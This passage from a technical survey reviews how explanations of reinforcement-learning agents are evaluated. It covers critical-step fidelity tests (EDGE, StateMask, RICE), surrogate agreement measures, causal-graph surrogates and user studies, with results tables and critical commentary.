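These three methods, from 2021 to 2024, established the test and remain common points of comparison. EDGE learns from recorded episodes alone, without access to the agent's network. A recurrent network summarises each step, a Gaussian process (a statistical model in which similar inputs give similar outputs) captures correlations between steps and between episodes, and a linear formula predicts the final reward. The formula's coefficients are the importance scores. Guo and colleagues report higher fidelity than the alternatives on three games.

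But a step that predicts the result may not have caused it. If an agent is already winning by step 150, the state at that step predicts victory whatever the agent does next. In its basic form, EDGE also uses the same coefficients for every episode, so it can adapt the explanation to a single episode only through correlations between steps.

StateMask instead intervenes on the agent's actions. It trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to let the agent act or to substitute a random action. The mask learns to substitute actions where it can without changing the agent's average return. A step's importance is the probability that the mask lets the agent act. In all ten games, StateMask had higher fidelity scores than EDGE and two methods based on the agent's value estimates. The comparison favours StateMask somewhat, because it is trained with the same kind of random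 substitution that the test uses.

RICE simplifies the mask's training by assuming that a random action is never better on average than the agent's own. The mask can then maximise return plus a small bonus for each randomised step. This cut training time by 16.8%, with fidelity similar to StateMask's. The assumption is awkward for a method meant to repair flawed agents, because it rules out states where the agent does worse than chance. Cheng and colleagues had already tried maximising return directly in the StateMask study and found that it gave less faithful explanations for poorly trained agents.

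*MAGIC-MASK* (2025), a method for teams of agents, uses "fidelity" differently, to mean how similarly the agents behave when they share the same masked steps. It also presents a smaller loss of reward after disturbing its critical steps as a strength, whereas in the StateMask test a small loss means that the steps were wrongly marked as critical.

### What else can change the return

Longer disturbances do more damage wherever they occur. The StateMask study also attacked agents at the steps each method marked as important. The table shows the resulting percentage-point change in win rate. Value-max ranks states by their estimated value, and LazyMDP ranks them by how far the best action's Q-value exceeds the average.

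| Game and share of steps attacked | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 10% | −63.0 | −0.4 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| Pong, 30% | −71.1 | −70.1 | −62.6 | −86.9 |
| StarCraft II, 10% | −70.0 | −77.3 | −72.0 | −83.0 |
| StarCraft II, 30% | −97.0 | −97.0 | −97.0 | −97.0 |

In Pong, Value-max seems useless at 10% but nearly matches EDGE at 30%. In StarCraft II, all four methods tie at 30%, presumably because the agent then loses every game. Subtracting log(l/L) corrects for window length only if damage grows in proportion to that length. A pole-balancing agent might recover from three random pushes but not from ten, and a short window would then make a critical moment look harmless.

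The agent's later actions also affect the result. A good driver can correct a swerve, so a dangerous moment may appear unimportant. Random actions can push the agent into states it never met in training, where it keeps making mistakes, and the test then attributes all the later damage to the marked steps. If the agent has two chances to score and needs only one, spoiling just one of them changes nothing, as with the braking car's two obstacle sensors. StateMask also notes that a helpful step and a harmful one in the same episode can offset each other.

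Taking the absolute value of d counts random differences in return as damage. Suppose luck alone decides each game, and the agent wins half the time, with a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If a replay draws new random events, its result will differ from the original half the time even if the agent takes the same actions. The average |d| is then 0.5, and a 10-step run in a 200-step episode gets the same score of 2.30 as before. Testers can detect this problem by replaying many times without changing any actions and measuring how much the return varies.

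In a random environment, repeating the recorded actions may not lead back to the marked state, so RICE restores saved simulator states instead. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does the same for language agents, including any state hidden from the agent. From each saved state, it compares the action taken with one drawn from a reference distribution, and the same fixed policy finishes both versions. Averaged over hidden states, the difference between the two success rates equals the expected advantage of the chosen action over the reference. Because the difference is signed, chance variations cancel out over many replays.

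Random actions may also be harmful everywhere. On a narrow bridge, any ten random steering commands could send a car over the edge. The best control is to randomise many other windows of the same length in the same episode. If randomising the marked window lowers the reward by 0.5 and randomising the others lowers it by 0.45 on average, the marked window is barely more damaging than the rest. If the average for the others is 0.05, it is ten times as damaging. The difference between the two fidelity scores is log(d_marked / d_random), because d_max and the length cancel out. Some of the other windows should start at about the same time as the marked one, since an earlier disturbance leaves more time both to recover and to make things worse.

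A clear gap between a method's score and the score for random marks would show that the method can locate moments where random actions harm the outcome more than usual. It wouldn't show that the agent's own action there was the best one, or why the agent chose it. Cheng and colleagues included random marks as a control in the RICE study, and both RICE and StateMask scored higher than random in all eight tasks. The original StateMask comparison had no such control.

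### Does retraining from the marked steps help?

If the marked moments decided the outcome, practising them should improve the agent. EDGE tries random actions at the critical steps of lost games and, when one turns the loss into a win, stores it in a look-up table that the agent consults when it plays. StateMask tested this repair on Kick-And-Defend, a simulated penalty shoot-out, and the win rate changed by 0.00 points whichever of four methods chose the steps. The paper instead restarted training from the critical steps. This raised the win rate by 1.9 points in Pong and 2.4 in Connect 4 when StateMask's method chose the steps, and by 1.1 and 2.0 when EDGE's did.

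RICE mixes restarts from marked states with ordinary starts and rewards the agent for exploring unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues also ran RICE with randomly chosen restart states, so readers can calculate how much of the improvement depends on the marks.

| Task | Before | Random restarts | Marked restarts | Share of gain achieved by random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
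| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Malware mutation | 42.2 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 42% |
| Selfish mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 33% |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 21% |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 | none |

In the first four tasks, which use simulated robots, restarting mid-episode and exploring produced nearly all the improvement, wherever the restart was. The marks seem to matter much more in the other four, although the malware scores vary widely between runs (standard deviation about 8).

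Retraining from critical states can also improve the agent mainly in those states. In a case study of the malware task, where the agent edits a malicious file to get it past a detector, the original agent succeeded 33.8% of the time. After training only from critical states, it succeeded 50.8% of the time when it started from those states but 36.2% from the normal start. Mixing in normal starts raised this to 58.4%, and adding exploration raised it to 68.2% without changing which states were marked as critical.

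Training more on the decisive moments may also bring no improvement, even when they are correctly identified. A penalty kick can decide a match, for example, but more practice won't help an agent that already takes it perfectly. The RICE study acknowledges this and suggests filtering out states where the agent has already settled on the best action.

The marks were more directly useful in finding a bug in the malware task. The agent repeatedly compressed the same file and received a similar reward each time, but RICE marked only the first compression as important. This led the researchers to the reward function, which compared each version with the original file instead of the previous version, so it rewarded the agent again for the same progress. They fixed this and also tripled the intermediate rewards, and a newly trained agent succeeded 72.0% of the time, up from 42.2%. Because they made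 both changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the bug fix, but anyone can verify the bug by reading the reward function.

### Ranking whole episodes

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values, multiplied by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal:

I(s, a) = [ max Q(s, ·) − min Q(s, ·) ] · | V(s) / V(s_final) |,

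where V is the estimated value of a state. An episode's importance is its average score. In Lunar Lander, the five episodes with the highest importance had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. Using the Q-value gap alone, the top five averaged 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, a swinging-arm task, the difference was slight (68.8 steps against 70.0).

They then replayed the best episode, each time forbidding the agent's original action at one state and letting it continue normally. In both tasks, every alternative was worse than the original, whereas some alternatives to the episode chosen by the Q-value gap were better than that episode. This is good evidence that the metric found a strong episode, but it doesn't validate the scores of individual states, because the procedure deviates at every state in the episode, not just the "critical states" mentioned in the abstract.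 Clifford F and colleagues leave replaying only from pivotal moments to future work. Their existing replays could already provide a better test by showing whether the highest-scoring states were also those where deviating worsened the outcome most.

The Q-value gap can also be misleading. If four actions have Q-values of 10, 10, 10 and −100, the gap is 110 even though three of the four actions are equally good.

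### Separating skill from luck

An agent can win through good choices or through luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the credit for one episode among its actions. The value of a set of steps is the original return minus the return when a baseline policy chooses the actions at those steps. To get the second return, the method replays the episode, reusing the recorded random events wherever the state and action are unchanged and drawing new ones elsewhere.

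Their test has a known answer. The first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the right final action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss straight after the first choice pays 1 or 0, and the final action does nothing. With a baseline that acts at random and no discounting, the credits work out as follows:

| Episode | First action | Final action |
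|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right final action | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Luck branch, coin pays 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck branch, coin pays 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The final action on the luck branch correctly gets no credit. But in a single episode, choosing the luck branch and winning earns more credit than choosing the skill branch, because the replay keeps the winning toss. Only averaging over tosses removes the luck from the first action's credit, which then comes to zero. Li and colleagues use this kind of average as the training reward, but someone explaining one game would see the single-episode credit of 0.25.

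The timing of the toss also affects the credit. The method assumes that random events under different actions are independent. If the coin were tossed at the final step, changing the final action would therefore trigger a new toss, and that action would get about 0.19 of credit for a lucky win. This assumption is harmless when finding the best policy, but it can distort the explanation of a single game, and nobody could tell from a log whether the coin would have landed the same way after a different action.

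When agents trained on a 100-step version without added reward noise, several existing methods matched or beat the new one. With noise of standard deviation 3, the new method succeeded more often than all the others. In a second task, which required a long chain of correct choices, it worked well only when combined with a technique for replaying important stretches of past episodes, so faster learning again doesn't validate the credits alone.

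The choice of baseline policy can completely change the explanation. In DoorKey, an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, which takes 13 steps. With a random baseline, the steps up to the door share the credit almost evenly, because every one of them has to be right. If the baseline instead heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because the baseline would have taken them too. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

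## Measuring how well a simpler model copies the policy

One can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate an opaque policy, and then examine the surrogate instead of scoring the policy's features. The surrogate is often a decision tree, which picks an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pole leans more than two degrees to the right. TabularSHAP, for example, explains an agent using an ensemble of trees that copies it.

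A surrogate is informative about a policy only if the two behave alike. The usual measure is action agreement, which many papers simply call fidelity. It is the share of tested states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action:

agreement = (1/N) · Σ 1[ surrogate(s) = policy(s) ],

where the sum runs over the N tested states and 1[…] is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the two match in 940 of 1,000 states, agreement is 94%. The formula suits agents that choose from a list of actions. A surrogate for the greenhouse agent would almost never output exactly the same cooling power, so a tester would have to allow some tolerance or report the average error.

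### Common actions and easy states

A common action can inflate agreement, just as it can inflate masked accuracy in Flappy Bird. If a driving agent coasts ten times for every time it brakes, a surrogate that always predicts coasting agrees with it 91% of the time. A tree with 95% agreement has an error rate of 5%, compared with 9.1% for that surrogate. Averaging the agreement rates for the two actions lowers the score of the surrogate that always predicts coasting to (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%.

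One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents in *ReShap* chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so the decision tree that copied it had a single leaf and agreed with it perfectly. The paper rightly treats this result as uninformative.

Agreement also depends on which states the tester samples. Consecutive moments of a game are nearly identical, so splitting a recording at random into training and test states leaves most test states with a near-duplicate in the training set. Holding out whole episodes for testing avoids this. Even then, easy stretches can dominate the score. On a long motorway journey, a surrogate for a driving policy could agree with it 99% of the time and still be wrong at every junction.

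*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) addresses this with a method called VIPER, which trains decision trees to be most accurate in critical states, where one wrong action can forfeit all later reward. As *MAVIPER* (2022) explains, VIPER samples its training states according to the weight

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

the gap between the value of the state and the value of the worst action in it. A state whose two actions are worth 10 and 9.9 has a weight of 0.1, and one whose actions are worth 10 and −90 has a weight of 100.

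Researchers could use the same weights to score a surrogate. If a test set contains 99 states with a weight of 0.1 each and one critical state with a weight of 100, a tree that differs from the policy only in the critical state has an ordinary agreement of 99% but a weighted agreement of 9.9/109.9, or about 9%.

### Letting the copy act

Most published scores are calculated on states that the original policy visited. When the surrogate acts on its own, one wrong action can take it to a state the policy never visited, where it may make further mistakes. If a surrogate agrees with the policy 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it makes four wrong choices on average in 200 steps and has about a 2% chance of making none.

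*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that a copy can match recorded actions for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, a network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions well, but on the road the light comes on only after the car starts braking, so the network can't use it to decide when to start.

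The same effect appeared in Pong when researchers added a symbol showing the previous action to the screen. Networks trained with the symbol had lower error on held-out recordings than networks trained without it, but earned less reward when they played.

A common remedy is DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced. DAgger runs the copy, records the action the original policy would have taken in each state the copy reaches, and adds these states and actions to the training data. VIPER trains its trees with a variation of this method.

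Testers can do the same when they measure agreement. The policy is a program, so querying it in a new state takes almost no effort, whereas a human driver can't safely demonstrate what to do in every near-accident. If agreement is 95% on the policy's own states but 70% on the states the surrogate reaches, the surrogate may predict the policy's next action during normal operation, but it isn't reliable enough to simulate a whole episode.

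### Recent scores

Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, trained surrogates on states near the borders between actions. Their method, an extension of SILVER, computes Shapley values for each recorded state, sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions, and picks one state about halfway between each pair of clusters. It then labels each of these states with the action the policy takes there and fits a surrogate to them. Ms. Pac-Man has 9 actions, which make 36 pairs, so each surrogate learned from only 36 states. In Road Runner, which has 18 actions, each learned from 153.

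In these tests, a surrogate's agreement with the agent did not reliably indicate how well it played. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action, agreed with one agent 82.9% of the time but played badly. In Road Runner, a decision tree agreed with another agent only 54.7% of the time but outscored it. Qian and Zhao conclude that agreement does not measure how well a surrogate performs the task. A higher score also does not make a surrogate a better explanation of the policy, since the Road Runner tree chose a different action from the agent in about 45% of states.

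*ReShap* drops the border states and trains on every state the policy visits. In Lunar Lander, its surrogates for a DQN agent gave these results:

| Surrogate | Agreement | Return, as a share of the policy's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The paper treats return as the primary measure and agreement as secondary, and it ranks the logistic regression higher here. That makes sense if the goal is a readable replacement for the agent, but if the goal is to explain the agent, a surrogate with twice the agent's return is further from the original than one with half. The percentages may exaggerate both differences, because this was one of the weaker agents and dividing by a low return inflates any gap.

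Linear regression did far worse, with a return of −1,471% for the same agent. It predicts an action's number and rounds it. In Lunar Lander, 0 means do nothing, 1 means fire the left engine and 2 means fire the main engine, so a prediction midway between doing nothing and firing the main engine results in firing the left one.

The tree shown to the reader may also differ from the tree that was scored. *ReShap* prints trees that stop after three questions, for legibility, but reports agreement and return for the full trees, so the short trees need their own scores.

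In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) use a graph as the surrogate. It groups similar states into clusters and shows which action the agent tends to take in each cluster and where that action leads. They tested it on an agent that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using about 2,000 time steps and averaging over five graphs. The graph's action agreement was 63.4% in normal play and 42.8% when an attacker, at a 50% attack rate, forced the agent to take harmful actions in risky states.

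Shefin and colleagues drew new graphs from the attacked agent's play, so the 42.8% measures how well a graph can copy a mixture of the agent's choices and the attacker's. The fall therefore does not mean that the explanation of the original policy became less accurate. They attribute it to the agent's less consistent behaviour under attack.

One of their results also shows how a common answer can inflate a score. Two of their repairs to the agent add a separate safety policy that can take over from the normal one. For one of these repaired agents, the graph correctly identified which policy was in charge 94.7% of the time, but the normal policy made most of the decisions, so always naming it would also have scored well. The graph's action agreement for the same agent was only 31.7%.

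### A causal graph as the surrogate

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) combine imitation with causal claims in *CausalXRL*. An action influence model ties each causal link to an action. They consider this unhelpful in strategy games, where many units act at once and each type of unit has fixed abilities. Their method instead estimates how the quantities a human player cares about affect one another.

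Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which bases produce workers, and barracks produce three types of fighter, called Light, Heavy and Ranged. The agent observes a board of 16 by 16 squares with 27 values each, or 6,912 numbers. Experts replace these with a short list of features, such as the number of enemy barracks. The method then works as follows:

1. Replay the trained agent's games and store the features each time one of them changes.
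2. For each pair of features j and i, fit a model that predicts the next change in i from j and all the other features. The model is a sum of many small regression trees, which output numbers instead of actions.
3. Compare the model's prediction when j is one standard deviation above its average with its prediction when j is at its average, leaving the other features as they were.
4. Collect many such differences and keep a link from j to i if the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile excludes zero.

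For instance, the method would keep the link from barracks to Light fighters if the estimated effect ranged from 0.1 to 0.6, but would drop it if the range were −0.1 to 0.6, which includes zero. The links form a global graph for all games, and the same fitted models give a local graph for a single state, with a strength for each link.

Zhang and colleagues call this rule conservative. It can miss a feature that helps in some states and harms in others, because the range of effects would then include zero. They suggest looking instead for clusters of states with similar effects.

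An appendix shows that the graph depends on the cut-off. Widening the range from the central 90% of estimates to the central 95% removed five links, including those from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavy fighters. Both links are real, since only bases produce workers in the game and only barracks produce Heavy fighters. The number of bases probably changes too rarely for its effect to show in the data, much as Yu and colleagues' StarCraft graph missed the link from workers to money.

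Widening the range to 99% removed three more links, including those in both directions between blue Heavy and blue Ranged fighters. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate their local graphs and interpret the two negative links as a trade-off in what the agent produces. They also describe links that disappear under a stricter cut-off as less stable.

### What the prediction test measures

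To check the graphs against behaviour, Zhang and colleagues ran trained agents for 200 episodes in each of four environments and used the local graphs to predict their actions. For each feature with a link to the action, they fitted another sum of trees to predict the action, then combined the predictions in proportion to the strength of the links. This table gives the accuracy, which is action agreement under another name:

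| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The graph beats the linear model in every environment and the single decision tree in all but CartPole. The ranking by F1-score, which combines precision and recall, is the same. These are good results for a surrogate, but several features of the test make it hard to attribute them to the causal graph.

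A sum of many trees usually predicts better than one tree, with or without a graph. The comparison doesn't include a sum of trees that uses all the features freely, so the 5.7-point advantage in MicroRTS-Lite could come entirely from the more flexible model. The predictions also use features that the graph does not identify as causes, so high accuracy doesn't show that the features it does identify are enough to determine the action.

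The test set also includes only states in which the local graph has a link to the action, and the paper does not report how many states this excludes. If this excluded half of all states, 86.0% accuracy would guarantee correct predictions in only 43% of them.

More fundamentally, a feature can predict an action without causing it, as the greenhouse's second light sensor does, so a graph that links the wrong sensor to the action would pass this test.

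The other computational test measures only how fast the method builds a graph. With 14 features, it took 0.5 seconds, while two standard causal discovery algorithms took 20.9 and 7.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues did not compare any of the graphs with a true one, so the test does not show whether the method's graphs are accurate. They could have checked this for the links between state features in CartPole, whose equations are public, or in an environment with planted links, such as the one Yu and colleagues built.

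Zhang and colleagues present the graphs as surrogates of the policy's behaviour over the recorded games, not as a reconstruction of its internal reasoning. The prediction test supports that modest claim, at least for the states it covers, but it doesn't validate the arrows in the graphs.

### Causes that nobody recorded

The arrows depend on conditional ignorability, the assumption that no unrecorded variable affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect once the recorded features are held fixed. Zhang and colleagues justify this assumption by stating that their features include all the relevant state variables.

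This is hard to accept for MicroRTS, where a few counts replace 6,912 numbers and leave out information such as positions. If an enemy army approaches the base, the agent may build more Ranged fighters while the army kills the agent's workers. Someone who sees only the counts could conclude that building Ranged fighters causes the agent to lose workers.

In the greenhouse example, suppose an expert lists temperature as a feature but leaves out both light sensors. Temperature has a variance of 8 and a covariance with sunlight of 2, so regressing the cooling power on temperature gives a coefficient of (3·2 + 8)/8 = 1.75. The true direct effect is 1. The error of 0.75 arises because sunlight raises both the temperature and the cooling power.

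Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem and added elapsed game time to the features, because events that tend to happen at the same stage of a game could otherwise look causally linked. This fixes one omission but shows that the original list was incomplete. The experts choose features that people can easily understand, but variables that are harder to understand can also distort the graph.

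The assumption is more plausible in environments such as CartPole, where the features are the whole observation. If the policy reads nothing else, no hidden variable can affect its action directly. But even with a complete set of features, we can't separate the effects of two that always change together, as the greenhouse's light sensors do.

### Eight strategy-game players

Zhang and colleagues also tested the graphs by asking eight people with at least seven years' experience of strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps after a given state in MicroRTS. Each person answered some questions with the local causal graph but no access to earlier states, and different questions with access to earlier states and Shapley-based feature weights but no graph.

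Participants answered 8 of 8 questions correctly with the graph and 4 of 8 without it. According to the paper, the study had too few participants for a statistically powered comparison and was meant to illustrate trends. If each person answered one question per condition, as these totals suggest, four people did better with the graph and none did worse. If the two explanations were equally useful, all four differences would favour the graph 1 time in 16.

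The questions may also have suited the graph. One was which type of allied unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy fighters. A graph with arrows from enemy Heavy fighters to allied units nearly shows the answer, whereas feature weights for the agent's action do not address the question.

Participants rated the local graphs between 4.0 and 4.75 out of 5 on questions about explanation and trust. They gave the global graph 4.5 for helping them understand the agent but 3.75 for containing enough information. One expert read the two negative links between Heavy and Ranged fighters as a contradiction until the experimenter explained the trade-off.

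### Perfect copies that differ inside

A surrogate with none of these problems could agree with the policy in every state that occurs and still use different features from the policy, as the greenhouse policy's twin does.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found the same thing in trained networks. They trained 100 networks to copy one optimal policy for a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Only the random seed differed between training runs. Using a model checker, a program that computes every state a policy can reach and its probability, they showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically.

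Any of these 82 networks would be a perfect surrogate for any other, yet their gradients ranked the features differently. Fuel came second in some and third in others, and the taxi's horizontal position ranged from second to fourth. The rankings are themselves open to doubt, because the top feature for every network listed in the paper is a flag for whether the task is over, which presumably never changes while the taxi is still driving. But the networks clearly differ internally, and measuring action agreement could not have revealed that.

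Five networks with different rankings diverged in behaviour when Gross and colleagues made the task longer by adding jobs. With seven jobs, one network always finished, another finished 94% of the time, a third 18% of the time, and two never did. The policy they had all copied always finished. The study doesn't show that the differences in ranking caused the divergence, because it has no comparison group of networks with the same ranking, which might have diverged just as much.

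To find out which features a policy uses, a tester has to separate features that normally occur together. De Haan and colleagues suggest switching the brake light on or off and watching whether the expert brakes. For a trained policy, the tester can give both the policy and the surrogate edited states, such as ones in which the two light sensors give conflicting readings, and measure how well their outputs agree. The earlier objection to unrealistic states applies here too.

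### When agreement is enough

Many people who use a surrogate don't need to know which features the policy relies on. For example, an operator who wants to know when the greenhouse will next draw a lot of power can use a surrogate that reads either light sensor, as long as both work. High agreement with the policy may be enough for predicting its behaviour in familiar states.

The best evidence for this comes from Farooq and Iqbal (2026), *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*. They trained decision trees to copy the networks that control five simulated drones, which must capture three targets on a grid. On held-out states, the trees' outputs matched the networks' 97.9% of the time. They then used a model checker to calculate how often various events would occur under the trees, and ran 10,000 simulated episodes to measure how often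 the same events occurred under the networks.

| Event within an episode | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| All drones keep a safe distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The trees do slightly worse than the networks on safety in every row, so they give a cautious estimate. The differences are at most 0.6 percentage points, but they are larger than their margins of error, so they are probably real.

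The agreement score alone could not have justified this conclusion. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. For 200 steps, that is 0.003 + 200·0.021 = 4.2, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability. The bound is loose because it allows for every disagreement to cause a collision. Only 7% of disagreements happened when another drone was within two squares, while 68% happened in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in communication range. Farooq and Iqbal think this is why the trees predicted collisions better than captures. Another surrogate with the same 97.9% agreement could have made its errors when drones were close together and a collision was more likely.

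The trees are also hard to read. Each one contains about 1,800 questions, and shorter trees agreed less often with the networks (91.2% with at most ten questions in a row, against 97.9% with fifteen). The trees are mainly useful because a model checker can search them exhaustively, which it could not do with the networks. The paper suggests auditing them by extracting the 8 to 15 questions that lead to collision-prone decisions.

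The results apply to drones that start in random positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered or deliberately awkward starts could change the risks, and note that the model checker can test the same trees from any new set of starting positions. But the 97.9% figure for how well the trees copy the networks also comes from random starts, so the tester would have to measure it again first.

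## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can match a policy closely and still be useless to its reader, as with the drone trees that contain about 1,800 questions each. Finding out whether an explanation helps people requires testing it with them, which researchers in this field seldom do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

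User studies use opinion measures and performance measures. Opinion measures are ratings of satisfaction, trust, understanding or confidence, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Performance measures record what people can do with the explanation, such as predict the agent's next action, identify its goal, find a fault or work with the agent.

### When opinion and performance disagree

The clearest evidence that the two can conflict comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The advice came with an explanation that either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

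People answered 46% of the questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its advice, and 74% with advice and explanations. When the AI was wrong, people whose explanations showed similar meals answered 63% correctly, compared with 48% for those whose explanations listed ingredients. Yet 63% of participants preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted that version more.

In a separate experiment, other participants had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. The two kinds of explanation tied at 64%, so this test did not show the 15-point difference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that prediction forces people to study the explanation, while people making their own decisions can skip it. The same could just as easily happen with explanations of an agent.

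Ratings can also be unrelated to whether an AI did its job. In *GAUGE* (2026), people rated 150 conversations with AI agents that had a task to complete. The agent failed in 57.5% of the conversations that got high satisfaction ratings.

People's opinions of an explanation still matter, because they may not use one they dislike. Trust can also be measured by how well people perform a task. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) gave participants a particular goal and asked which of two Pac-Man agents they would choose to play for them. Their trust is well placed if they choose the agent that suits the goal.

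### Choosing a task

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should measure whether explanations change what people do. They propose tasks in which people debug an agent or work with one.

| Task | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts the agent's action in a given state | Reveals little about plans that take hundreds of steps |
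| Goal | Picks the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Sub-goal | Picks what the agent will try to achieve next | Sub-goals have no agreed definition |
| Counterfactual | Changes the state so that the agent acts differently | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Teamwork | Completes a task with the agent | The team may do well without any explanation |

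One suggestion for teamwork is to record the joint score and how often the partners get in each other's way. Time taken is easy to record for any task but noisy.

Finding faults is closer to what a developer does. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a trial in which 37 people who received explanations and 33 who did not had to identify what had caused an agent to fail. Researchers can score such answers most reliably if they planted the fault themselves.

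The task also limits which explanations researchers can test. A sentence that states the agent's next action gives away the answer to a next-action question, and a counterfactual explanation usually contains the answer to a counterfactual question. Researchers can avoid this by explaining the agent in some states and testing people on others.

### Control groups, scoring and sample size

Gyevnar and Towers recommend a control group that gets no explanation, since people may guess well using common sense. The control group should otherwise see the same material. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, the control group saw the correct answers without the explanations. A stricter control would be a placebo, such as an explanation of the same length taken from a different agent. If people do equally well with the placebo, the content of the real explanation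 didn't help them.

The test states should be new to the participants, or they can answer from memory. Some should show the agent doing something odd, because anyone who knows the game can predict a sensible move.

Researchers need to compare participants' scores with the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% when there are four options. They also need to score a "don't know" option carefully, because its value affects when guessing is worthwhile. If a correct answer earns 2 points, "don't know" earns 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing between two actions also earns 1 point on average, but guessing between three earns only 0.67.

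For two groups of equal size, a common rule of thumb for the number of people in each is

n ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of half a standard deviation requires 64 people per group. Repeated answers from one person are not independent, so 400 answers from 100 people are weaker evidence than 400 answers from 400 people.

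Participants must also understand the task and resemble the eventual users. Zhang and colleagues admitted people to their MicroRTS study only after a quiz on the game and on causality. The 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) were students, most of whom used language models often in their work, so the results may not apply to the general public.

### Predicting a StarCraft agent

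Madumal and colleagues ran one of the more careful prediction tests, using explanations they generated from action influence models. They divided 120 online participants evenly into four groups. Each person watched five 15-second clips of a StarCraft II agent. Those in the explanation groups could ask why the agent had taken an action, or why it had not taken another, and received a short text with part of the causal graph.

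Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. Four clips involved a causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers, and four required them to combine chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
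| Explanations that name relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Video only | 8.53 |

People scored higher with causal explanations than with the video alone (p = 0.006) or with relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). Scores with the detailed version were not significantly higher than with either. People given causal explanations made about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8, a modest gain over the 4.2 made with the video alone. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, almost as many as the video-only group averaged. But giving no points for that answer hardly changed the averages, so people must rarely have chosen it.

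Participants also rated the causal explanations 0.7 to 1.0 points out of 5 higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and level of detail. Self-rated understanding was only 0.4 points higher with causal explanations, not a significant difference (p = 0.32), even though the group that received them predicted best.

None of the four trust ratings (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety) differed significantly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people need to interact with the agent for longer before they trust it, or that the agent is not a trustworthy player. If the agent plays badly, an explanation that made people trust it more would have been harmful.

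Some of the participants' gain may have come from learning the rules of StarCraft rather than learning about the agent. The causal graph describes how the game works, and most participants had little experience with the game. A control group that got the same graph as a guide to the game, with no mention of the agent, could have separated these two effects.

### Identifying the agent's goal

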